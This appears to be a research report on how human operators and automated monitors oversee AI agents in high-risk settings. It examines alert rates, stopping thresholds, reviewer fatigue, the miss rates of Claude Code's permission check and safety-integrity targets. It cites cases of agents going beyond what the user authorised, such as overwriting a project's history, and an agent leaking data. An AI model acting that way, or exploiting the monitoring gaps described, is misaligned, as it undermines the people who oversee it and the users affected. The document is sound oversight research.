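Here $a_j$ is 1 if atom $j$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The constant $b$ cannot be positive. No weight can be negative, so an active atom can raise the probability but not lower it. Suppose $b = -3$, runway edges and threshold markings each have a weight of 2, and the horizon has a weight of 1. An image with edges and markings but no horizon gets a probability of 73%, and one with only the horizon gets 12%.

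An image in which the network recognises nothing therefore starts close to being rejected. This could avoid the problem with Dario and colleagues' feature monitor, which had little to examine when the model found no runway.

At one setting, the regression used only 34 of the 512 atoms and reached an AUROC of 0.96. About 78% of the chosen atoms were content atoms, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The network itself placed 82% of its weight on content atoms, and its median error was 1.9 pixels.

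However, the share of content atoms does not explain the network's accuracy. A second version, trained from scratch, had almost the same share (80%) but a median error of 3.2 pixels.

The AUROC also measures performance on an easier task than the one an operator faces. To produce failing cases, Valentin and colleagues cropped the images to leave all four runway corners outside the picture. The monitor learned to tell pictures with a runway from pictures without one. The test did not include images in which the runway was visible but the network misplaced the corners. An error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

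The researchers report no comparison with a simpler detector, such as Mahalanobis distance, on the same images. They also acknowledge that the sorting fails if all four sources share some irrelevant property. For example, if every image showed a clear sky, an atom for clear skies would be classed as content.

Still, this monitor comes closest to what the operator needs, because its evidence changes when the network lacks a basis for its answer, and it identifies what is missing. But it depends on a task narrow enough that someone can list the relevant features in advance. This is possible for runways, which all have edges and markings, but not for an agent that must handle any request a customer might make.

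### What an operator without machine-learning training can use

Flehmig and colleagues warn that experts tend to design transparency tools for other experts. An operator in a control room can't interpret an activation or a saliency map (a heat map of pixels). In the 2020 tests by Adebayo and colleagues, participants judged models mainly by their predicted labels even when they had saliency maps.

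The deployer therefore has to translate the output of each tool into terms that belong to the operator's own work. These examples are made up:

| What the tool produces | What the operator could read |
|---|---|
| Atoms 41 and 87 are inactive | The system found no threshold markings on this runway |
| Probe score 5.8, threshold 4.7 | In earlier tests on new kinds of task, 60 of 100 wrong outputs scored this high, and 5 of 100 right ones |
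| A chain of thought of 3,000 words | The agent relies on three readings, listed here beside the sensor records |

The wording in the second row gives the operator both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction in Bayes' rule. The deployer can get these numbers from past runs with known outcomes by counting how often each sign appeared in the wrong runs and in the right ones. This requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but it requires a fair number of failures on unfamiliar tasks, which a reliable agent rarely produces.

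A summary of the agent's reasoning is easier to read than the full text, but it may be less useful. Li, Ma and colleagues warn that a summary can remove the hesitation and self-correction a reader would need to judge how sure the model was, and can make the reasoning seem more coherent than it is. They did not test this. The deployer could keep the original text one click away and mark the places where the agent changed its mind.

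*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that suit this purpose. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether the text contains everything needed to reach the answer. Neither measures whether the answer is right, as the null-character case shows.

For that, the operator needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent. In the hydrogen example, readings from a second pressure sensor and a gas detector would reveal more about a suspected leak than more of the agent's reasoning would.

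## How the operator decides on an alert

An operator who receives an alert can let the agent proceed, interrupt it or start a fallback. The right choice depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 inputs a day and would mishandle 1% of them. Its monitor flags 95% of the inputs that the agent would mishandle and 5% of the rest:

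| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent would be wrong | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Agent would be right | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts, or 16%, point to real errors. If the agent works 24 hours a day, the operator gets an alert every 2.4 minutes on average. A catch rate of 95% is also optimistic, since the three monitors on Dario and colleagues' landing system together caught less than half of the errors.

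If engineers improve the agent until it mishandles only 0.1% of inputs, the same monitor raises about 509 alerts a day, of which fewer than ten (under 2%) are real. The operator's workload barely changes because most alerts were already false alarms, but each alert is now less likely to be real.

### How many alarms one person can handle

Refineries and chemical plants have long had the same problem. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) lists targets from the main industry guides, including EEMUA 191, from an association of equipment users, and the American standard ISA-18.2. The target is about one alarm every ten minutes per operator console. About two is sub-optimal and more than two is poor. The monitor in the example raises about four. (The targets predate EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of EEMUA 191.)

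The target exists because an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the process respond. At that pace, 590 alerts a day would take 98 hours of work, enough to occupy four people around the clock. One operator working nonstop could handle 144 of them, leaving 446 unhandled.

To stay within 144 alerts and still catch 95 failures, the monitor could raise only 49 false alarms. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.5%, and two-thirds of its alerts would then point to actual failures.

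These targets are rules of thumb. According to Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, they rest largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees that wrote the guides. Ten minutes may also be too short for a novelty alert, which lacks the known cause and prepared response of a well-designed process alarm.

Many plants far exceed the targets. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) gives averages of 900 to 2,000 alarms a day in different industries. Operators may cope by ignoring alarms, as they routinely did with 300 to 400 a day at the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998. Digital Refining's *Demystifying alarm management standards* warns that some plants use unrealistic estimates of how often operators will fail to respond, especially where alarm rates are too high. A deployer who counts the operator as a safeguard for an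 AI agent could easily make the same mistake.

Alerts can also come in bursts, which an average doesn't show. The plant guides define a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and novelty alerts would often come in floods because a change in conditions affects many inputs at once. In severe fog, Dario and colleagues' novelty monitor rejected 95% of images. An agent with 10,000 inputs a day receives about 69 every ten minutes, so a 95% rejection rate would produce about 66 alerts in that time.

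### When to intervene

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent is wrong. Let $C_{\text{error}}$ be the cost of letting a wrong output through, and $C_{\text{stop}}$ the cost of stopping a run that would have succeeded. Letting the agent proceed costs $p\,C_{\text{error}}$ on average, and intervening costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{stop}}$. Intervening is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{stop}} + C_{\text{error}}}$$

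If an error does 50 times as much harm as a needless stop, the threshold for intervening is a 1/51 chance, or about 2%, that the alert is real. An alert with a 16% chance of being real is far above that threshold, so the operator should intervene even though the agent is probably right.

The rule assumes that stopping a failing run prevents all the harm and has no downside. If it prevents only half the harm, the error cost in the formula falls to 25 and the threshold rises to about 4%, but the operator should still intervene.

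At these costs, the operator should intervene on all 590 alerts without reading any of them. A program could do that faster than a person, who would also tire. The operator is useful only if they have information that separates the 95 real alerts from the 495 false ones.

### When a transparency report can change the decision

The transparency report is supposed to supply this information. Suppose it looks reassuring in 90% of the cases where the agent is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong. About 484 of the 590 alerts then come with a reassuring report, and the agent is wrong in 38 of those. A reassuring report lowers the chance of an error from 16% to about 8%, which is still four times the threshold.

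The same report can be useful for a more reliable agent:

| Agent's failure rate | Chance of error after the alert | After a reassuring report | After a worrying report | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 8% | 54% | Always intervene |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 10% | Intervene only if the report is worrying |

For the less reliable agent, stopping every flagged run costs 495 a day in needless stops. An operator who trusts the reassuring reports makes only about 50 needless stops but lets 38 errors through, for a total cost of about 1,950, roughly four times as much. For the more reliable agent, following the report costs about 240 a day, about half as much as either stopping every flagged run or stopping none.

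A report therefore helps only if its contents could move the probability of failure across the threshold. For the agent with a 1% failure rate, a reassuring report would have to appear in no more than about 9% of failing cases to do so. A fluent explanation is unlikely to meet that standard, but a reading from a second sensor might.

The operator also needs the starting probability. This is hard to measure if every alert stops the run, because nobody learns which of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The deployer could let a random sample of flagged runs finish in a test environment and count the failures.

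### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

People don't usually calculate like this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes three tendencies that could affect an operator:

- **Automation bias:** people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.
- **Anchoring:** people agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view.
- **Approval fatigue:** people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them.

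**Dangerous commands.** Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people review permission requests from Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

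The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although people who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic used the result to support replacing most prompts with its own automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company gave no false-alarm rate for that comparison.

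**Faults that pass the checks.** An operator who reviews an agent's work may have to catch faults that are less obvious than a dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent fault that passed the checks in the other two. According to the instructions, the checks covered only basic functions.

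Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed it. Their average confidence was almost the same whether or not they found the fault, so a supervisor could not have used these ratings to decide which work to recheck.

Time on task was a better sign of whether participants caught the fault. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though part of the difference may be the time it takes to repair a fault. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Gaze and heart-rate measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

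Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so an operator's knowledge of the task may matter more than familiarity with the agent.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, participants supervised the agent through its usual display of plans, actions, summaries and screenshots. On a task that compared annual aquarium passes with daily tickets, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another task, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart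 in the browser had only two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

The researchers then built a new display that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. They measured its effect with Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Participants found errors faster with the new display ($g$ = −0.65 for time), but their overall accuracy hardly changed ($g$ = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display ($g$ = 0.85). The study had only 12 participants, so these estimates are rough. Still, a deployer who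 timed operators or asked whether they liked the new display could conclude that it worked when it had barely improved their decisions.

### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. A positive $g$ in this table means that the combination did better:

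| Comparison | $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – on tasks with a fixed set of choices | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – on tasks that create content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

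On average, people with AI advice did better than people alone, but worse than the stronger of the two alone. The combination helped most when people were better at the task than the AI. In one set of experiments, an AI classified bird photographs with 73% accuracy and people with 81%, and together they reached 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 55%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

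Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well the human and AI performed together. Explanations may still help in some cases, because the comparison is across experiments that differ in many other ways. But this result gives a deployer no reason to assume that adding an explanation will improve decisions.

An operator decides on an alert by choosing from a fixed set of options, and combinations of people and AI did worse on this type of task. The AI may also be more accurate than the person more often now, because models have improved greatly since 2023. However, the operator sees only flagged inputs, on which the agent does worse than usual. The agent in the example is right 99% of the time overall but only 84% of the time on flagged inputs. A person who is right 90% of the time on both would be less accurate than the agent overall but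 more accurate on flagged inputs. A deployer should therefore compare the two on flagged inputs before assigning the decision to a person.

### What users do in daily work

Experiments may not show how people behave in their own jobs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is conceptual.

Usage records from Claude Code give a partial view. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

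Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data less favourably, as showing that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. The higher interruption rate is also less impressive given that only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The records also don't show how many mistakes users failed to notice.

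In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on complex ones. These figures are approximate because they rely on Claude's classifications.

### Ranking alerts by severity

A deployer can reduce the operator's work by treating alerts differently according to the harm an error would cause. The stopping rule shows how. If a needless stop still costs 1 and the chance of an error is 16%, the decision depends on the cost of an error:

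| Cost of an error | Threshold | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | Let the agent proceed unless the report is worrying |
| 50 | 2% | Intervene whatever the report contains |
| 500 | 0.2% | Intervene whatever the report contains |

The operator needs to read the report only for the cheapest errors. For the others, an automatic fallback could start at once.

The plant guides recommend that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. At 590 alerts a day, an operator would then get a high-priority one about every 49 minutes. But a deployer can't label alerts just to fit these proportions, because the labels have to reflect the actual harm. In Boston and colleagues' audit test, levels fixed in advance kept the main defect from reaching human review.

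*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) also recommends ranking whole deployments, so that an agent that checks loan applications for compliance would get closer monitoring than one that summarises meetings. Ranking reduces the number of cases to review but doesn't make the difficult ones easier to decide. The paper also points out that a reviewer has to know the subject, for example to tell a defensible judgement on a client from a discriminatory one.

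### Sending only some cases to a person

Another remedy is a deferral rule, which determines who or what decides each case. Claude Code's automatic check is an example. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check works in this order:

1. Fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project that the user can undo.
2. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer on every other action and leans towards blocking.
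3. If the filter objects, a slower check reasons about the action before deciding.
4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and calls the user.

The slower check reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of actions in a sample of Anthropic's own traffic. But the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

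Whether this is a good exchange depends on the costs. Suppose the same rates applied to 10,000 actions, of which 100 were dangerous:

| | Dangerous actions blocked | False alarms | Cost if a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 93 | 842 | about 1,170 |
| Filter and slower check | 83 | 40 | about 890 |

The slower check is worth using under these assumptions. If a miss were more than about 77 times as harmful as a false alarm, the fast filter alone would be better. This threshold depends on how common dangerous actions are, and 52 cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely.

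In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The user can judge what they agreed to better than the check can, so it makes sense to ask them. Vaccaro and colleagues' results support this, since combinations of people and AI did best where the people were better at the task than the AI. But only three of their experiments assigned parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The average gain in those three was 0.22 (confidence interval −0.42 to 0.87), so it is unclear whether dividing the work this way helps in general.

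The agent can also decide when to ask the operator a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic cautions that it may not ask at the right moments.

### Keeping the operator in practice

Flehmig and colleagues worry that an operator who acts only in emergencies will become desensitised, so they recommend regular interaction with the agent during normal operation. They did not test this recommendation, and the permission-prompt experiment suggests that frequent interaction can also make people less attentive.

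The kind of interaction may matter more than the amount. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. This may partly reflect preferences, since a user can reject a sound plan for one they like better. Most action requests are probably safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Still, reviewing a plan takes more thought than approving one command, and there are fewer plans to review.

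Seeing a failure might also keep people alert, though perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had failed visibly. When one correct task came between the visible failure and the silent fault, they caught only 1 of 11. Those 11 faults came from six people's sessions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Overall, people were no better at catching silent faults after a visible failure than before one.

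The effect of feedback may last longer. Halfway through the study, participants learned how their first three solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent faults, up from 28%, although their confidence hardly changed. Every participant received the feedback, so practice could also explain the gain. A deployer could try this by checking a sample of past alerts and showing operators which of their decisions were right.

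### Undoing actions and falling back

A deployer can also change the costs in the stopping rule. For example, if the bank holds an agent's payments for a day, someone can cancel a wrong one. If this cuts the cost of an error from 50 to 5, the threshold for stopping rises from 2% to 17%, and the operator can let far more runs continue. The lower cost depends on someone noticing the error within the day. An operator who is confident in a faulty result, as most participants were when they missed a silent fault, won't cancel the payment.

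Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to review each one. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its sample of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate, 10,000 actions would produce 80 requests for approval, well under the 144 alarms a day that the plant guides allow. But Claude judged each call separately, and several reversible steps can add up to something irreversible. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where undoing a change is often easy. An agent that controls machinery would probably have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

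A good fallback makes a needless stop less harmful. If the agent that monitors hydrogen bunkering can hand over to a slower fixed procedure, a false alarm delays the delivery instead of cancelling it. If this halves the loss from a stop from 1 to 0.5, the threshold falls from 2% to 1%, so the operator should intervene more readily. The fallback has to work under the unfamiliar conditions that caused the alert. A fixed procedure that relies on the same broken pressure sensor as the agent would offer no protection.

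### The danger of stopping midway

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can cause harm, although the stopping rule treats an intervention as a return to safety. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and has deleted a batch from the old one but not yet written it to the new one. If the operator stops it then, those records are lost, even though the agent was working correctly. Similarly, stopping an agent after it has charged a customer but before it has placed the order leaves the customer worse off than if the agent had never started.

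If stopping an agent that is right does 20 units of damage at such a moment instead of 1, the threshold is 20/70, or about 29%. An alert with a 16% chance of being real is then below the threshold, so the operator would let the agent continue to a safe point. If stopping does the same damage when the agent is wrong, the threshold rises to 40%. The right decision can therefore change between steps even when the probability of an error doesn't, so the operator needs to see which state the agent is in. A transparency report limited to the agent's reasoning might leave out that state.

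The deployer can shorten the periods when interrupting the agent is dangerous. The agent could write each batch to the new database and verify it before deleting anything. The designer could also group steps so that the system either completes or undoes the whole group, and have an ordinary stop take effect at the end of a group. The operator would still need an emergency stop for cases where waiting is worse than interrupting a group. For physical equipment, the designer has to define a safe state for each stage of the work, because cutting the power may leave a valve open.

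Claude Code's automatic check avoids some of this danger because it blocks a single action before it happens and lets the agent continue. The agent then usually needs only one retry after a false alarm. But when the agent runs without a user present, the system has no one to alert after repeated blocks, so it terminates the process. It doesn't undo completed steps, and the job may remain half-finished until someone checks on it.

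## What monitoring can and cannot assure in high-risk uses

A hospital or chemical plant needs to know how often the agent, monitor and operator will fail together, and whether that is rare enough. Safety engineers already have a way to set limits on how often equipment may fail.

### Targets for a safety function

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, such as emergency shutdowns and railway signals. It applies to safety functions, each of which must do one specific thing to prevent an accident. In its overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar.

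The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the strictest. Intertek (2026) gives these limits from the 2010 edition, and the last column comes from IEC's overview:

| Level | Chance of dangerous failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
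| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A safety function's risk reduction factor is one divided by its chance of failure. If a fatal accident would otherwise happen about once in 10 years, a SIL 1 function with a factor of 80 reduces this to about once in 800 years.

Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* why there are two failure measures. For a rarely needed function, engineers measure the chance that it is broken when it is needed, because it can be broken for months without causing harm. For a function in constant use, they measure how often it fails, because it can cause an accident as soon as it does. The standard's suggested dividing line is one demand a year.

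Most agents would have to meet the hourly limits. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and, even with monitoring, gets 0.5% of them dangerously wrong. That rate would fall in the SIL 2 band for a rarely needed function, but at this agent's pace it means about two dangerous failures an hour. Even SIL 1 requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

### When the agent and its monitor fail together

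Now suppose an agent has the rare task of shutting off a fuel supply when a leak starts, and it fails on 5% of demands. In tests, a monitor and operator together missed 10% of failures. If their misses are independent of the agent's reasons for failing, the chance that a leak continues is

$$0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005$$

or 0.5%, which is in the SIL 2 band. The monitor and operator alone would not reach even SIL 1, because they have a risk reduction factor of exactly 10 and the lowest level requires more than 10.

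The multiplication is valid only if the 10% miss rate also applies to the failures that this agent has in use. Suppose instead that a share $s$ of the agent's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor and operator, who still miss 10% of the rest. The combined failure rate is then

$$0.05 \times \big[s + 0.10\,(1-s)\big]$$

| Share of failures with a shared cause | Combined failure rate | Band |
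|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | SIL 2 |
| 10% | 0.95% | SIL 2 |
| 20% | 1.4% | SIL 1 |
| 50% | 2.75% | SIL 1 |
| 100% | 5% | SIL 1 |

The result no longer falls within the SIL 2 band once about one in nine failures has a shared cause. If all failures have a shared cause, the monitor and operator add no protection.

The two layers of the proposal can easily fail from the same cause. The operator never sees a mistake on a familiar input, because the novelty detector flags only unfamiliar ones. A broken pressure sensor could mislead both the agent and the detector, and the agent's report may then repeat the mistake.

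HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises designers to prevent such common-mode failures with diverse technology, independent utilities and physical separation, and gives a relief valve as one example.

A separate shutdown system without AI can therefore be worth more than a monitor. Suppose leaks start twice a year, the agent fails to stop 5% of them, and the shutdown system has a risk reduction factor of 150, as in IEC's valve example. If all the failures are independent, the results are:

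| Protection | Average time between uncontrolled leaks |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 10 years |
| Agent, monitor and operator | 100 years |
| Agent and shutdown system | 1,500 years |
| All of them | 15,000 years |

A sensor-based safety system needs a simple measurement that defines danger, such as pressure or gas concentration. No sensor can measure whether an agent has chosen the wrong diagnosis. For tasks like diagnosis, the monitor and operator may be the only protection, and it is hard to establish how often they miss errors.

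### Why a number within a band is not certification

The figures in the table of safety levels describe random hardware failures, such as a valve that wears out. The software company itemis explains that probabilities are not a meaningful way to assess systematic faults, which include mistakes in a specification or software. Such a mistake affects every copy of the system whenever the same conditions occur.

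According to the IEC, safety levels exist because systematic failures became more important. In the 1970s, designers concentrated on random hardware failures, but as systems grew more complex, they also had to address design mistakes. An agent's errors are largely systematic because every copy has the same model and instructions, though chance affects which runs fail.

The standard therefore sets requirements for the development process at each level, covering safety management, staff competence and every stage from concept to modification. ABB, an equipment manufacturer, describes three parts of the calculation that verifies a level: the failure rate, the system's tolerance of hardware faults and its protection against systematic faults. A measured failure rate of 0.5% for an agent would address only the first.

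IEC also summarises an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of them, changes after commissioning in 20%, design in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation in 6%. The sample is small and the study did not concern AI agents. Still, it shows a limit of testing against a specification. If the written operating domain leaves out a dangerous condition, the tests will probably leave it out too.

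### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose an agent and its monitor complete $n$ independent trials without a failure. If their true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still gives this record a 5% chance is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Thirty trials without a failure therefore show only that the rate is below about 10%. Stricter targets need far more:

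| Rate to rule out | Level whose limit this is | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | SIL 1 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | SIL 2 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | SIL 3 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | SIL 4 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

A function needed once a year would take 30,000 years in service to produce the evidence in the last row, so testers have to simulate the demands.

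Testing the agent and the monitor separately takes almost as many demands as testing them together. If the agent fails less than once in 100 demands and the monitor misses less than one failure in 100, undetected failures occur less than once in 10,000 demands. Each of the two rates takes 299 trials to test, but each trial of the monitor requires a failure by the agent. An agent that fails once in 100 demands needs about 29,900 demands to produce 299 failures. Inserting artificial errors is quicker, but then the testers have to assume that the monitor catches real errors equally well.

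The trials also have to be independent and resemble actual use. Running 300 scenarios 100 times each gives 30,000 runs, but none of them provides evidence about a scenario missing from the list. This is a particular problem for a novelty monitor, which is meant to handle conditions that nobody listed.

The evidence also stops being valid when the system changes, so Pan and colleagues recommend a written reliability case that states when to renew it. If a supplier updates the model every month, the deployer would need about 1,000 trials a day to keep a 1-in-10,000 claim current. For agents that modify themselves, they would treat each retained change as a new version that must be requalified.

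A few hundred trials can show that an agent fails on fewer than 1% of demands. That modest level of reliability might be enough where an independent safety system prevents the worst outcomes.

### Which tasks leave the operator enough time

Flehmig and colleagues exclude real-time decisions from their framework. They consider it best suited to healthcare and safety-critical parts of the process industry, where there is time to deliberate. But the time available depends more on the task than on the industry.

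For an operator to prevent harm, the following has to hold:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The terms on the left are the time the monitor takes to raise an alert, the time the alert waits for attention, the time the operator takes to decide, and the time the action takes to take effect.

Suppose an agent in a process plant wrongly reduces the cooling of a tank, which will then overheat in 30 minutes. The monitor takes 1 minute to raise an alert. The operator spends 10 minutes on an earlier alarm and another 10 on the new alert, and the tank takes 5 minutes to respond. The total is 26 minutes, so the operator succeeds, but one more 10-minute alarm in the queue would raise it to 36 minutes, which is too late. An operator is also too slow to replace a valve that must open within 2 seconds.

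**Aviation.** An airliner approaching at 140 knots on a 3-degree slope descends about 12 feet a second. From 200 feet, it reaches the ground in about 16 seconds, which is far too little time to read an agent's reasoning trace. When an agent prepares a flight plan the day before, there is plenty of time to read its trace before the flight.

In clinical care, an agent that adjusts a drug infusion could cause harm within minutes, whereas a doctor may have days to check an agent's draft report on a routine screening scan.

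In most of the remaining high-risk tasks, the agent prepares something that a person can hold back, such as a treatment plan, a maintenance schedule or a proposal to restart a machine. The operator could review every output instead of waiting for an alert. Using a monitor to select outputs for review saves work but may reduce safety, since nobody checks the outputs it lets through.

For faster tasks, the monitor would have to start the fallback itself. The transparency report then plays no part in the decision, and false alarms directly reduce the system's availability. In the runway experiment, for example, the three monitors rejected 41% of images.

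Having enough time also helps little if the detector doesn't recognise unfamiliar cases. Dennis Ulmer, Lotta Meijerink and Giovanni Cinà tested this on real medical records in their 2020 paper *Trust Issues*. They chose clinically realistic patient groups that differed from the training data and tried a wide range of methods for estimating a model's uncertainty. Almost none of the methods identified these patients convincingly. The test used conventional models and stored records, so it doesn't show how clinicians would have responded to alerts.

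### Failures that come to light late

In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. They give no details of what went wrong or how Meta found out, so it is unclear whether a novelty detector would have helped.

It does show why the time to detection matters. If a monitor had raised an alert after 5 minutes and an operator had taken 10 minutes to act, the exposure would have lasted 15 minutes instead of 120. The faster response would still not have recovered any data copied in the first minute. Restricting the agent's access beforehand could have prevented the exposure. Srikumar and Nguyen respond to this kind of argument by saying that restrictions only work against failures someone predicted, and that monitoring is for the others. A deployer can reasonably use both, with restrictions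 for foreseeable harms such as a data leak.

Late detection also weakens the evidence from trials. The $3/n$ limit assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, 30,000 trials with no observed failures show a failure rate below about 1 in 5,000, not 1 in 10,000.

Deployers may not keep the records they would need to find a failure later. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that storing every model call, reasoning step and tool call can be too expensive, and the data are often spread across several companies. They recommend selective logging. In computer networks, engineers may record one packet of data in 1,000, but sampling at that rate would be far too sparse for rare failures. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and makes about one dangerous mistake a day, a log of one action in 1,000 would capture a mistake about once every 1,000 days.

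A two-stage check like the one in Claude Code avoids this gap because the first stage, which takes little computation, examines everything. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this approach to reduce the computing overhead of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%. Those classifiers detect policy violations, so the reduction may differ for ordinary faults.

### What standards and aviation guidance ask for

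ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, offers guidance but sets no requirements for a product to meet. Flehmig and colleagues read the report as placing highly autonomous systems in a category for which current methods cannot reduce the risk enough. They propose their framework partly in response, but without test results the framework does not change that assessment. A successor to the report, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements.

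Dario and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) stresses the need for OOD monitoring in aviation. EASA also wants developers to write an operational design domain (ODD) for each AI component and then collect training data that represent it. A monitor can then check inputs against a defined domain, but this does not establish how many errors it will catch, and the runway monitors missed more than half.

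### What the EU's AI Act requires

Five articles of the AI Act apply most directly to monitoring high-risk systems. The provider is usually the developer, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | People can oversee the system effectively, notice anomalies, override its output and bring it to a safe stop |
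| 15 | Provider | The system is appropriately accurate and robust, and performs consistently |
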